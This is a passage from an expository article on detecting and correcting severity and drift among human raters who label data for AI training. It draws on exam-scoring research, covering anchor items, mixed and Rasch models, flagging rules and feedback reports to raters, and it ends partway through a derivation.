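NAEP, like ETS, has current scorers re-mark answers from earlier years, which testing specialists call trend scoring. Song and colleagues distinguish it from validity scoring, which uses hidden check items like the seeds in English exam marking. A labelling company can use both. Either method needs fewer labels per rater to detect a shift in the whole pool than to measure one rater's severity, because all the raters' labels contribute to the same estimate. If the old and new labels each carry noise of 0.9, the average change over 100 relabelled items has a standard error of 0.13, ignoring differences in severity between the old and new raters. The company would probably detect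 a shift of 0.3. With 400 items the standard error falls to 0.06, and the company would almost certainly detect it.

The company has to choose carefully which old items to relabel. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) found that common statistics for comparing old and new scores can mislead, depending on how staff sample responses for rescoring. Reweighting the sample corrects the expected values, but the usual significance tests may still not apply. Relabeling only the responses that scored well the first time can also mislead, because part of a high score is luck. Suppose true quality varies between responses with a standard deviation of 1.0. A response that originally scored two points above average is then, on average, only about 1.1 points better than the typical one, so a second rater will score it about 0.9 points lower even if nobody's standard has changed.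 A random sample of old items avoids this problem. ETS's check groups old responses by their original score, so even without drift, the top group's scores would fall somewhat and the bottom group's would rise.

Anchors measure a rater's usual standard only if the rater thinks they are ordinary work. Raters can recognise an anchor if they have seen it before, if the responses read like an older chatbot's, or if colleagues have shared a list. They may then take extra care with it, and the company will overestimate how well calibrated its raters are. Keeping a large stock of anchors drawn from real past work, and replacing them periodically, makes them harder to recognise.

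Anchors also become outdated. If a company rewrites its instructions in March to penalise flattery, a reference score set in January may now be too high for a flattering response. The company would then flag the raters who followed the new instructions. NAEP's staff update their scoring notes after each assessment and record how they applied the scoring guide to new types of answer, so that later scorers can follow the same decisions. A labelling company needs similar notes, and needs to rescore or retire its anchors whenever the instructions change.

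The hardest case is an anchor whose reference score is in dispute. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed OpenAI data in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*. The data came from 15 trained raters, who scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. Where two raters scored the same summary, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attributed the low values to skewed scores, since most raters gave many 7s. But even on factual accuracy, more than a fifth of the paired scores differed by at least two points. If a company takes one expert's 6 as the right answer for a disputed item, it will mark down raters who had good reason to give a 4.

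Averaging several experts' scores makes the reference score more accurate, up to a point. If three experts each judge with noise of 0.9, their average has a standard error of 0.52 for one anchor and still 0.12 for a set of 20. Collecting more labels from raters does not reduce this error. It affects all raters who label the same anchors equally, so it does little harm when the company compares raters with each other, but the company can't conclude from those anchors that its pool is 0.1 points too lenient. Old labels are often good enough for detecting drift, because the reference score only has to stay the same, even if it is wrong.

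### Estimating severity

With this design in place, the company can estimate severity by comparing each rater's scores with the scores other people gave the same responses. Those people have their own severities, so a statistical model has to estimate everyone's at once. The simplest suitable model is a sum:

$$y_{ri}=\mu+\theta_i-\rho_r+\varepsilon_{ri}$$

This formula adds $\mu$, the average over all raters and responses, to the earlier formula for a rating. Quality, $\theta_i$, is now how far response *i* is above or below that average, while $\rho_r$ is still the rater's severity and $\varepsilon_{ri}$ the noise. The model treats quality, severity and noise as draws from three bell curves and estimates the width of each. Statisticians call it a mixed model because it combines a fixed quantity, $\mu$, with random ones. Treating severity as random also shrinks the severity estimates for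 raters with few labels somewhat toward the average.

Homer (2020), in *Re-conceptualising and accounting for examiner (cut-score) stringency*, applied a model of this kind to the practical exam that foreign-trained doctors take before they can work in Britain. Examiners are assigned to stations at random. At each station, the exam board calculates a pass mark from the examiner's scores and overall grades. Homer modelled these pass marks as the sum of a general average, an examiner effect, a station effect, an effect for that sitting of the exam, and noise. The data covered 547 examiners and 330 stations. Differences between examiners accounted for 56% of the variation in pass marks, and differences between stations for only 6%. Unlike a plain average, each examiner's estimate accounts for the stations they were assigned. But half the examiners appeared in the data six times or fewer, so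 many of the individual estimates are rough.

The alternative is the many-facet Rasch model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a version with separate thresholds for each rater, which in logarithms is

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{score } k+1)}{\Pr(\text{score } k)}=\theta_i-\rho_r-h_d-t_{rk}$$

As before, $\theta_i$ is quality, $\rho_r$ is severity and $h_d$ is the difficulty of dimension *d*, such as coherence, all in logits. The new term, $t_{rk}$, is larger for steps that rater *r* is reluctant to take. Suppose a response has a quality of 1, the dimension is of average difficulty ($h_d=0$) and the threshold for the step from 3 to 4 is 0.5. A rater of average severity then has log-odds of 0.5 of giving a 4 rather than a 3. If the score is one of those two, it will be a 4 about 62% of the time, compared with about 38% for a rater one logit stricter.

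In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, all raters share the same thresholds. Giving each rater separate thresholds lets the model detect central tendency, the habit of avoiding both ends of the scale. On a five-point scale, a rater with this habit readily gives a 2 instead of a 1 but rarely a 5 instead of a 4, so that rater's thresholds lie far apart. Among the 15 raters of OpenAI's summaries, Rater 10 stood out for central tendency and was also one of the three strictest.

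Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each of the 19 sources of summaries, most of them AI systems, and found that the same rater's severity varied from source to source. Some of this variation may be noise, because only 371 summaries had scores from at least two raters. That is about 20 per source, and connecting 15 raters takes at least 14 links between pairs of raters. They also tried a single model with a term for the source but could not estimate it from these data.

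Both approaches treat a rater's severity as a stable trait. They model each rater as "an independent expert" and not as a "scoring machine", in the words of Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*. The mixed model gives severity in points of the rating scale, which is easy to explain to a rater or a manager. But it assumes that a strict rater takes the same number of points off every response, which can't be true for a response so good that nearly everyone gives it the top score. The Rasch model handles the ends of the scale better, but it has more parameters and a less familiar unit. Neither model can make up for missing links between raters.

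A single severity figure per rater may also be too crude. Zhang and Esposito's second reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than the first on the AI agent's response delays but only 0.13 stricter on the structure of the conversation, and flagged fewer critical failures. The two reviewers differed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether the video had frozen. A company that collects ratings on several criteria should estimate severity for each one.

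### Deciding whom to flag

The company needs to know a severity estimate's margin of error before it tells a rater that something is wrong. Suppose again that the standard deviation is 1.0 for true quality across responses and 0.9 for rater noise. A rater's raw average over *n* random responses varies with both, so its standard error is $\sqrt{1.0^2+0.9^2}/\sqrt{n}$. If the company instead compares the rater's scores with well-estimated scores for the same responses, differences in quality cancel and the standard error is only $0.9/\sqrt{n}$.

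| What the company compares | Standard error, 25 labels | Standard error, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's raw average with the pool's | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| The rater's scores with one colleague's scores for the same items | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| The rater's scores with well-estimated scores for the same items | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Comparing a rater with a single colleague is hardly better than using the rater's raw average, because the comparison adds the colleague's noise and mixes the two people's severities. Most of the gain comes from items that many raters have labelled or from good anchors. But both take a lot of labelling. If anchors make up 5% of the work, a rater has to label 500 items to produce 25 anchor scores, and 2,000 to produce 100.

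A common rule is to flag anyone more than two standard errors from the pool. A sound rater will be that far off by chance about 4.6% of the time, so in a pool of 200 sound raters the company will wrongly flag about 9. Collecting more labels per rater doesn't reduce that number, because the limit shrinks with the standard error, but it does improve the chance of catching raters who really are too strict or too lenient. A rater who is 0.3 points too strict has a 37% chance of being flagged with 25 well-compared labels and a 91% chance with 100.

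With 25 labels, the flagged group can therefore contain more sound raters than unsound ones. If 20 of the 200 raters are 0.3 points too strict, the company will flag about 7 of them, along with 8 of the other 180. Frequent checks increase the number of sound raters flagged. If all 200 raters were sound and the company tested them every week for six weeks, using new labels each time, it would wrongly flag about 49 of them at least once. Raising the limit to three standard errors would cut that to about 3, but with 25 labels the company would catch only 9% of the raters who are 0.3 points too strict.

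Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish mention another rule: flag raters below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile on each measure. This always flags about 5% of the pool, or 10 raters in 200, whether everyone rates well or 40 people rate badly. It can help a supervisor decide whom to check first, but it can't show that anyone has a problem.

A safer rule flags a rater only when their difference from the pool is both statistically significant and above a minimum size. With enough labels, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant, so the company could ignore anyone less than 0.3 points from the pool. Before considering a warning or a change in pay, the company should give a flagged rater more shared items and have a supervisor read some of the rater's labels.

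### Linking separate groups with shared videos

Sometimes whole groups of raters never see the same work, such as when a company buys labels from two vendors or a medical school examines students at two hospitals. Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023), in *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, tested a way to link such groups at Keele University in England. Its fourth-year students went through 16 stations, each with a simulated clinical task and an examiner. Eight groups of examiners worked across two sites, and each of the 126 students met examiners from only one group.

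The researchers filmed volunteer students at every station and chose four videos of each. After the exam, they invited all the examiners to score the videos from their own station. *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, an earlier study of the method, had settled on four videos as a compromise between strengthening the links and limiting the demand on examiners' time. The video scores made up 11% of the data and let a many-facet Rasch model put all eight groups on one scale.

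The model estimated that a student of the same ability would have received 22.13 points out of 27 from the most lenient group and 20.28 from the strictest, a gap of 6.9 percentage points. Group 5 had the lowest raw average and so looked the harshest, but after linking it ranked second most lenient, because the model estimated that it had examined weaker students. The two sites differed by only 1.3 points overall. Adjusting the marks would have moved about 27% of students up or down by at least a tenth of the class ranking, but would have changed only one student's pass or fail result.

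The links were thin, however, because examiners scored videos on only 47% of possible occasions, and on only 31% at one site. The strictest and most lenient groups both worked at that site, so some of the 6.9-point gap between them may be noise, as Yeates and colleagues recognise. Two earlier studies of the method found gaps of 5.7 and 7.1 points, which makes a gap of this size more believable.

The examiners also knew that they were scoring videos for a comparison. Some of them had seen the same performances live, and their live and video scores differed by 0.28 points on average. But for a single performance, the difference could be around six points in either direction. The videos seem to be a fair measure of a group's standard, but we can learn very little about one examiner from four of them.

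In a later simulation, *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, Yeates and McCray (2024) tested whether adjusting marks using such links brought them closer to the truth. They simulated students with known true scores and assigned them to four groups of simulated examiners. When examiners at the two simulated schools were equally strict on average, adjustment using four videos increased the error by 2% if 80% of examiners took part and by 13% if half did. With eight videos and full participation, adjustment reduced the error by only 6%.

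Yeates and McCray's settings largely explain this result, which they call surprising. Each group had 12 examiners, whose severities varied with a standard deviation of 1.40 points, so the groups' average severities differed by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Each group also supplied about 38 video scores with a random error of 2.35 points, which left an error of about 0.4 points in the estimate of the group's severity, so the correction added about as much noise as it removed.

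When examiners at one school were stricter by 20% of the scale, the same procedure removed 71% of the error. This scenario suits the method well because Yeates and McCray gave the stricter examiners the abler students, which made the schools' raw averages equal and hid the whole difference in strictness. They recommend always using shared videos to monitor examiners, but adjusting marks only if sites differ by roughly 10 to 20% of the scale. For differences of 5 to 10%, they would train the examiners and leave the marks unchanged. The 6.9-point gap between Keele's examiner groups falls in that range.

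## How much raters' standards differ and drift

The gap between Keele's strictest and most lenient examiner groups came from a single exam, so it can't show whether the groups would differ as much a year later. A company that monitors its raters needs to know how far apart their standards are at one time, how much each rater's standard drifts, and how much the standard of the whole pool drifts. It can correct a fixed gap once, but it needs to keep checking a rater whose standard keeps changing, and it can detect a change shared by all raters only with anchor items. Exam researchers have estimated all three quantities under ordinary working conditions, although few studies cover more than one or two.

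### Differences between raters

Homer followed his work on pass marks with *Pass/fail decisions and standards* (2022), a larger study of the same practical exam for foreign-trained doctors. It used individual scores from 442 sittings between November 2016 and March 2020, in which 862 examiners gave 313,593 results to 17,604 candidates at 390 stations. Each result consists of a total from 0 to 12 and a separate overall grade from 0 (fail) to 3 (good). Homer fitted one mixed model to the totals and another to the grades, both with random effects for the candidate, the examiner, the station and the sitting.

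Examiners accounted for 15.9% of the variance in the totals and candidates for 11.4%, so a single total depended more on the examiner than on the candidate. For the grades, examiners accounted for 7.9% and candidates for 9.5%. The examiners' severities had a standard deviation of about 0.98 points. If severities follow a bell curve, two examiners picked at random would differ by an average of about 1.1 points out of 12 on the same performance.

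These shares are smaller than the 56% that Homer had found for pass marks because a pass mark combines the scores of many candidates. This averages out most of the noise in individual performances but leaves the examiner's severity in place. The same examiners can therefore account for over half the variation in pass marks and a sixth of the variation in another statistic. A percentage of variance is hard to interpret without knowing how much averaging came before it.

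Examiners who were strict on the totals also tended to be strict on the grades (the two severity estimates correlated at 0.76), which suggests that severity is partly a general habit. The examiner effect was smaller on grades, but grades had more unexplained variation (75.9% against 66.5%), and an 18-station exam scored only on grades would be slightly less reliable.

Homer's model gives each examiner a single severity estimate covering more than three years. An examiner who started strict and became lenient would come out as average, and the model would treat the change as noise. To detect such a change, researchers have to estimate severity separately for shorter periods.

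### Movement of individual raters

Raters' severity changes even over short periods. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) reviews several studies that found this. Lunz and Stahl examined essay and oral exams over three grading periods and found significant instability in severity between two of them. Myford found significant changes within a month among people who rated dramatic performances, regardless of their expertise. Congdon and McQueen found that trained raters' severity differed across seven days of rating in a large assessment. Park also followed the raters of a teacher certification test and a high school writing test month by month and found changes. These results show that drift is common, but not that it does much harm, because significant changes can be small.

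Agreed marks make it possible to track a marker's severity through a single season. In 2008, markers of England's national English writing test for 14-year-olds began entering their marks online, and an expert panel supplied "true" marks for comparison. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a University of Bristol report, used the differences to relate each marker's severity to the number of scripts already marked. A severity figure alone can miss central tendency, so *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) examined central tendency alongside drift in severity and the marker's experience.

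Over several years, a rater's past severity can become a poor predictor of their current severity. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of the writing paper in a national English exam from 2002 to 2014, using one measure of severity and two of consistency. Individual raters were unstable on these measures, which made it difficult, though not impossible, to predict how they would rate in the next exam. The group as a whole became more stable when the exam kept its raters, and less stable and harder to predict when few raters returned and many newcomers joined.

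A company that corrects this year's scores with last year's severity estimates can therefore make them worse. Suppose severities have the same standard deviation, $\sigma$, in both years, and a correlation of $c$ between the years. Without a correction, severity adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance of the scores. If the company subtracts last year's severity from this year's, even with perfect estimates of both, what remains is

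$$\mathrm{Var}(\rho_{r,2}-\rho_{r,1})=2\sigma^2(1-c)$$

Subtracting last year's estimate reduces the variance below $\sigma^2$ only if the correlation between years, $c$, is above 0.5. At 0.3, it increases the variance by 40%. The company can avoid this increase by multiplying last year's estimate by $c$ before subtracting it, which leaves a variance of $\sigma^2(1-c^2)$. But at a correlation of 0.3, this removes only 9% of the variance, so new overlap would help more than old records.

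### Movement of the whole group

The average severity of a pool of raters can drift over time, although individual raters' changes can also cancel out. Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024), in *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time*, analysed the Finnish-language speaking test of Finland's National Certificates of Language Proficiency from 2009 to 2019, with 104 raters, 45 rating sessions and 59,899 examinees. Using the many-facet Rasch model and generalized linear mixed models, they found that the raters as a group became somewhat more lenient. Better-prepared examinees could also raise scores over a decade, so any such conclusion depends on how well the analysis links the early sessions to the later ones.

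Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou found that the group's standard could also depend on the lead examiner, the community of raters and its practices, and whether people trained and rated remotely or on site. A labelling company makes similar changes when it appoints a new team leader or moves a project to another office, so it could schedule anchor checks around such events as well as at fixed intervals.

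In a companion study of the same data, *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou found that individual raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience, by an amount that depended on the type of experience. Raters who skipped sessions were more likely to rate inconsistently. Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou describe skipping a session as disconnecting from the community of raters, but people may also skip sessions because they are busy or losing interest, either of which could make them less consistent even if they attended.

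If raters become more lenient with experience, a pool that keeps its members will become more lenient over time. Regularly replacing raters would slow this drift, but the English-exam study suggests that a large intake of newcomers also causes instability. A stable pool is more predictable, but it still needs anchors.

Replacing raters can change the average score even when no rater's standard has changed. Suppose 20 raters leave a pool of 100, they were 0.5 points stricter than the pool's average, and their replacements match that old average. The pool's new labels will be 0.1 points more generous on average. No rater has drifted, so retraining the 80 who stayed would be a mistake. The company can distinguish this from drift by comparing the anchor scores of raters who were present in both periods. If those scores haven't changed, the shift came from replacing raters.

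The standards of a whole pool of raters can shift very little when an exam is well run. Corey Palermo, Michael Bunch and Kirk Ridge of Measurement Incorporated, an American scoring company, studied three years of an assessment used in several states, from 2016 to 2018. According to the company's summary, *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), they compared raters' scores with experts' scores for the same responses, using cross-classified multilevel models, which separate the effects of the rater, the response and the item when the same raters score many items. Scoring in mathematics stayed relatively stable. Raters became slightly stricter on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others.

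When the researchers applied these changes to students' final results, the cumulative effect was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide, or under a quarter of one percent of the range. The company was assessing its own line of work, but the study appeared in the *Journal of Educational Measurement* and used expert scores as an outside standard.

### Large rater effects and small effects on results

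Averaging mostly explains how drift can be less than one point when the examiner effect is larger than the differences between candidates. Each doctor in Homer's data goes through about 18 stations, usually with a different examiner at each. The severity of individual examiners has a standard deviation of 0.98 points, but the average severity of 18 randomly chosen examiners has a standard deviation of only $0.98/\sqrt{18}=0.23$. The first column of figures in the table comes from Homer's model of the totals, and the second applies the same calculation to all his variances.

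| Source of variation | Share in one station's total | Share in an average over 18 stations |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 11.4% | 68% |
| Examiner | 15.9% | 5% |
| Station | 5.7% | 2% |
| Sitting of the exam | 0.5% | 3% |
| Everything else | 66.5% | 22% |

Averaging a candidate's 18 station scores raises the share of variation due to differences between candidates from a ninth to two thirds, because a candidate's ability affects every score. The sitting does too, so its share also rises. For the same reason, drift across the whole pool of examiners doesn't average out, however many examiners a candidate meets.

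Combining scores may have helped the American assessment in another way, because drift towards severity on one essay trait can offset drift towards leniency on another when both count towards the same total. A developer who trains a separate reward model for each quality, such as accuracy or tone, would not get this offset.

Labelling companies also collect far fewer judgements per item than the doctors' exam does. If raters differed in severity as much as Homer's examiners, those differences alone would still give the average of three labels a standard deviation of 0.57 points. A reward model can average over thousands of responses, which reduces the effect of this error if the company assigned raters at random, but the error in any particular response's score stays large.

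A statistical model can also reduce the effect of severity. In Park's simulations, changes in severity hardly affected how accurately a model sorted essays into the rubric's categories. Changes in discrimination reduced accuracy more. The model estimates where each rater draws the line between categories, so it can adjust for a strict rater, but it can't recover distinctions that a rater failed to make. Raw averages don't adjust for strictness, so the result is less reassuring for a company that uses them.

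Thresholds are more vulnerable. Under the method Homer examined, the exam board fits a line relating station totals to overall grades and sets the pass mark at the total the line predicts for a borderline grade. The average pass mark was 46.8% of the available points with the raw scores, and 43.7% after the model removed the effects of examiners, stations and sittings, along with the remaining noise. Errors in the raw data had made the line flatter, and a flatter line predicts a higher total for a weak grade. The three-point difference shows that random error can push a cut-off in one direction, which matters to a company that uses noisy ratings to set a minimum score for a "safe" response. Because Homer used a simplified version of the board's procedure, the difference doesn't show that the real exam failed too many doctors.

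### Evidence from AI evaluation

Zhang and Esposito studied an AI interviewer whose output a company paid people to score against a rubric, a setup that closely resembles commercial labelling. A recording's fortnightly batch explained 1.4% of the variance in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. The increase is close to the examiner's share in Homer's totals, but it comes from only three reviewers, one of whom scored just 47 recordings, so three others could have produced a very different figure.

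The gap between the two main reviewers was large and changed only a little over three months, with no trend. The second reviewer scored below the first in all nine shared batches, by 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, with an average of 0.77. Some of that range is sampling error, but Zhang and Esposito's test rejects a constant gap (*p* = 0.015). A standard calculation from their batch figures puts the real variation in the gap at about 0.1 standard deviations. Comparing the two reviewers' scores can't show whose standard changed.

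The change of roster distorted the results more than this movement in the gap did. Between early May and August, it lowered the average by 0.34 standard deviations, which nearly hid the agent's improvement of 0.48 in the adjusted scores.

These adjusted figures assume that the interviews are comparable from batch to batch, that the rubric and the reviewers' interpretation of it stay the same, and that each reviewer's severity adds a constant amount. The third assumption is roughly true, because the gap moved little. The first is harder to accept, because the mix of candidates changed. Software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and the share of applicants who came through referrals fell from 79% for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August.

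Shared drift would violate the second assumption. Zhang and Esposito have some outside evidence that drift isn't the full explanation, because complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical issues in the same support system. Complaints don't depend on the reviewers' standards, though they do depend on who is willing to complain. Besides overlap in every batch, they advise companies to estimate the differences between reviewers within batches before reporting any trend, and to treat each new version of an AI judge as a new rater.

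Hidden repeats test whether a rater gives the same answer twice. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labeled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in papers on language technology as annoying, legitimate, unsure or unreadable. In each of two batches, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats (76%) and the other to 67 (84%). Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure", and few involved "annoying".

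Both showings of each repeated item fell within the same batch, so the repeats could not detect a change in standards between batches. Such a change may have occurred. The second annotator found 5.6% of uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with a flat rate within each. The evidence for a rise over the whole order of labelling is weak (*p* = 0.07). In a later set that also contained AI-written papers, the first annotator's rate for 2026 papers was 17.9%, up from 11.5%, and the second's was 5.0%, down from 8.3% over the first two batches. The samples are small and the surrounding items had changed, but the pattern is consistent with the two annotators' standards drifting in opposite directions. Repeating some items weeks apart, as well as within a day's work, would help a company detect such drift.

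The two annotators also wrote the paper and expected the newer papers to annoy them more, although they labelled each sentence without knowing its source. Paid labellers with a detailed rubric might be more consistent than researchers reporting their own annoyance, or less consistent if they hurried.

A much larger study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found that the quality of paid online workers' annotations was "extremely stable" over time, contrary to the claim that such workers tire or start to cut corners. It analysed nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where people may repeat the same task for weeks or months. Performance on the first five tasks was enough to predict a worker's long-term accuracy. The study also found that workers whose accuracy fell below the acceptance threshold did not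 improve to meet it and left of their own accord.

That is encouraging for tasks with a right answer, but a labeller can stay careful and accurate while becoming more generous. Five tasks are also too few to measure severity. With the noise of 0.9 points assumed earlier, the average of five well-compared ratings has a standard error of 0.4 points, more than enough to hide a labeller who is 0.3 points too strict.

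There is therefore little direct evidence on drift among paid preference labellers. Hata and colleagues measured accuracy in a large workforce, and Zhang and Esposito measured severity in a very small one. The Chatbot Arena votes cover 16 months and show standards rising, but they come from unpaid visitors who choose their own prompts. None of these studies followed a large pool of paid labellers for months and checked their severity against fixed items. Until a company does this with its own labellers, it has no good basis for assuming that their standards will stay as stable as the accuracy of Hata's workers or drift towards leniency like those of the Finnish raters.

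## Designing a report that compares a rater with the pool

When a company finds that its labellers' scores are diverging, it can show each labeller how their scores compare with everyone else's. The contents of this report affect how labellers interpret the comparison and whether they change their scoring. If the report contains only averages, labellers may move their own average closer to the pool's without judging any response more accurately.

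### What a report can show

The simplest report gives each rater's mean score. Hartwell and Campion, in *Getting on the Same Page*, studied full-time interviewers who scored job applicants on a seven-point scale. Once a year, managers emailed them a spreadsheet with every interviewer's mean rating, the number of interviews behind it and the overall mean. Random codes hid the interviewers' identities from one another but not from the managers. A mean is easy to read and act on, since a rater whose mean is too low can score higher.

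But a raw mean also depends on the work the rater received. In *Examiner training*, Crossley, Groves and colleagues (2019) describe reports for examiners of trainee surgeons in Britain and Ireland. One chart ranks all the examiners by mean score, and those at either end are invited in the caption to reflect on their own leniency. But the examiners worked at different stations, so a low mean could also come from a hard station. One examiner attributed his result to a very easy station, and he may have been right, but he could not check this from the chart.

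If raters judge the same items, a rater's deviation from the pool can't be due to having seen different items. Clinical exams can rarely offer this comparison. *Engaging clinical examiners with structured feedback to enhance assessment practices* (Wong, Moni and colleagues, 2022) describes a report given to 141 examiners in Queensland. It compared each examiner with colleagues at the same station, who had set the same task but seen different students. A labelling company can compare raters on shared items because it can send an identical response to as many of them as it likes.

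Showing the spread of a rater's scores is useful because a mean can't reveal central tendency. In *Examining the Impacts of Rater Effects in Performance Assessments*, Wind (2018) found that severity, central tendency and erratic scoring all had substantial effects on estimates of students' achievement. Hartwell and Campion's spreadsheet didn't show spread. Interviewers' ratings became more varied after the first report, but less varied again by the last period. Hartwell and Campion suggest that interviewers weren't managing spread, which the report didn't show, although few interviewers remained in the data by the last period.

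The full distribution of a rater's scores shows where on the scale they differ from the pool. A rater may have a low mean because they mark everything down or because they never give a 5, and the two problems need different corrections. In *Rater Feedback*, Sundqvist and Sandlund (2024) provide a template for teachers who grade spoken English. It shows a teacher's use of each grade beside the group's, and teachers use it to identify which grades they give more or less often than their colleagues.

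Raters also need to know how reliable the figures are. Hartwell and Campion's sample spreadsheet gives mean ratings to two decimal places for one interviewer with 14 interviews and another with 229, with no margin of error for either. A careful reader would trust the first mean less, but few readers could estimate how much less from the spreadsheet alone.

None of these statistics shows what a rater got wrong. In *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback*, Wendler, Leusner and colleagues (2019) surveyed 36 experienced ETS raters by telephone. The raters wanted feedback on accuracy to be immediate and concise, and to explain why a score was incorrect. What raters find useful may differ from what improves their scoring, but the request is reasonable, because a rater who learns only that they are 0.3 points too strict still has to guess which responses deserved higher scores.

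Individual items also reveal errors that cancel out in an average. Sundqvist and Sandlund's template shows one teacher's real grades for ten pupils beside benchmark grades from Sweden's education agency. The teacher's grades averaged only 0.3 of a grade below the benchmarks, but seven of the ten were wrong by one step, five too low and two too high.

If a company collects only comparisons, its report can leave out mean scores, because a rater's severity applies to both responses in a pair and cancels out. The report can instead show how often the rater picked the first response, called a tie, chose "much better" or rejected both responses, with the pool's rate beside each figure. Agreement on shared pairs replaces deviation on shared items, and the examples should be pairs on which the rater disagreed with most colleagues.

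### How raters read their reports

Crossley and colleagues asked 17 experienced examiners to think aloud as they read their charts. Many drew wrong or incomplete conclusions. One examiner mistakenly thought that one chart showed he was strict and another showed he was lenient, so he trusted the one he preferred. Others noticed one striking dot first and interpreted everything else to fit it. Several took the results personally, and one said that reading the report felt worse than his own final exam.

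Examiners who considered changing rarely planned a simple adjustment. They fitted the result into rules they already followed. One decided that candidates would now have to earn their pass with him. Such a rule could affect only borderline candidates or everyone, and the examiner has no way of knowing whether it will close the gap between him and the other examiners.

Wong and colleagues conducted 17 interviews before examiners received their reports and 12 afterwards. All but one of the later interviewees called the feedback useful, but some still saw no reason to change. Before the reports arrived, one examiner said he was lenient because he remembered his own exam nerves. Another said they might not want to change even if the comparison showed that they leaned one way. A third, interviewed afterwards, raised a fair objection to reports without examples. This examiner doubted that the comparison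 would help at all, because marking should come from a shared understanding of what a pass looks like.

A medical school in Singapore wrote its reports together with the examiners who would receive them. Nine examiners read the first version and found the statistical terms hard to follow, so the school added a glossary and graphs comparing each examiner with colleagues at the same station. The graphs showed adjusted averages, which compare examiners as if they had all scored under the same conditions. At first, all the examiners said the report wouldn't change their scoring. Among the seven who returned for the second version, some said they might become a little more generous or a little less lenient. One said that three reports in a year showing the same pattern would make them reconsider. The school didn't check whether anybody's scoring changed. Examiners who volunteer twice are also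 probably more interested in feedback than most.

### A sample report

The following report is for an invented rater who scored 160 responses on a scale of 1 to 5 in one round. Many other raters also scored 25 of those responses.

> You probably score a little more strictly than other raters. Most of the difference comes from strong responses. Please read the two examples before you change anything.

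| What we compared | Your average difference | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 25 shared responses, this round | −0.32 | −0.68 to +0.04 |
| 75 shared responses, last three rounds | −0.36 | −0.57 to −0.15 |
| This round: 5 that others scored low | +0.2 | −0.6 to +1.0 |
| This round: 10 that others scored in the middle | −0.2 | −0.8 to +0.4 |
| This round: 10 that others scored high | −0.7 | −1.3 to −0.1 |
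| 24 responses with a reference score, last three rounds | −0.30 | −0.67 to +0.07 |

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your scores this round | 5% | 20% | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| All raters' scores this round | 7% | 16% | 27% | 32% | 18% |

> In Example 1, about removing red wine from a carpet, you gave 3 and other raters averaged 4.6. The steps are correct and in the right order, and the response warns against hot water. Under the instructions, a response loses a point for a missing step but not for a plain style. In Example 2, about the deadline for a tax return, you gave 3 and other raters averaged 1.4. The response is well written but gives the wrong date. Under the instructions, an error that could cost the user money limits the score to 2. You can reply to this message if you think a reason is wrong. You don't need to match the percentages above, because the responses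 you rated may have been better or worse than average.

The report's first sentence states the main result in words, because Crossley's examiners often got it wrong when they had to extract it from charts. The report doesn't rank raters, despite what one of those examiners called the very powerful appeal of a league table, because a ranking always puts somebody last, even when all the differences are due to chance.

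This round's difference of −0.32 could be chance, while the three-round figure probably isn't. Raters also seem to respond more to longer averages. After the second report in Hartwell and Campion's study, an interviewer's average over all periods predicted later changes in scoring only slightly better than the latest average did. After the third report, only the average over all periods predicted them. But a long average is slow to reflect changes. A rater who was 0.4 points too strict for three rounds and then fully corrected this still has a four-round average of −0.3. If they correct that as well, they will become too lenient, so the report needs both the latest round's figure and the longer average.

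A report like this needn't be expensive once the shared items exist. Volkov, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the Rating Effectiveness of Personalized vs. Non-personalized Feedback to On-line Raters*, point out that automated personal feedback can cost considerably less than conventional methods of keeping raters calibrated. A person still has to write the reasons attached to the examples.

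### How much of the gap a rater should correct

Hartwell and Campion describe the rater and the report as a control loop. The rater compares their mean with the pool's and adjusts to reduce the gap, and the next report shows the result. A simple model of this loop, with illustrative numbers, shows how strongly a rater should react.

Let $d_t$ be a rater's true deviation from the pool in round *t*. The report shows $d_t+e_t$, where $e_t$ is error with a standard deviation of 0.18, the figure derived earlier for 25 well-compared labels. The rater corrects a fraction *k* of what the report shows. Before the next report, their standard also drifts by a random amount $w_t$ with a standard deviation of 0.10:

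$$d_{t+1}=d_t-k(d_t+e_t)+w_t$$

The rater thus keeps $(1-k)$ of the old deviation and adds *k* times the report's error, plus the new drift. If these three parts are independent, their variances add. In the long run the variance *V* is the same from one round to the next, so $V=(1-k)^2V+0.0324k^2+0.01$, where 0.0324 is 0.18 squared and 0.01 is 0.10 squared. Solving for *V* and taking the square root gives the long-run standard deviation:

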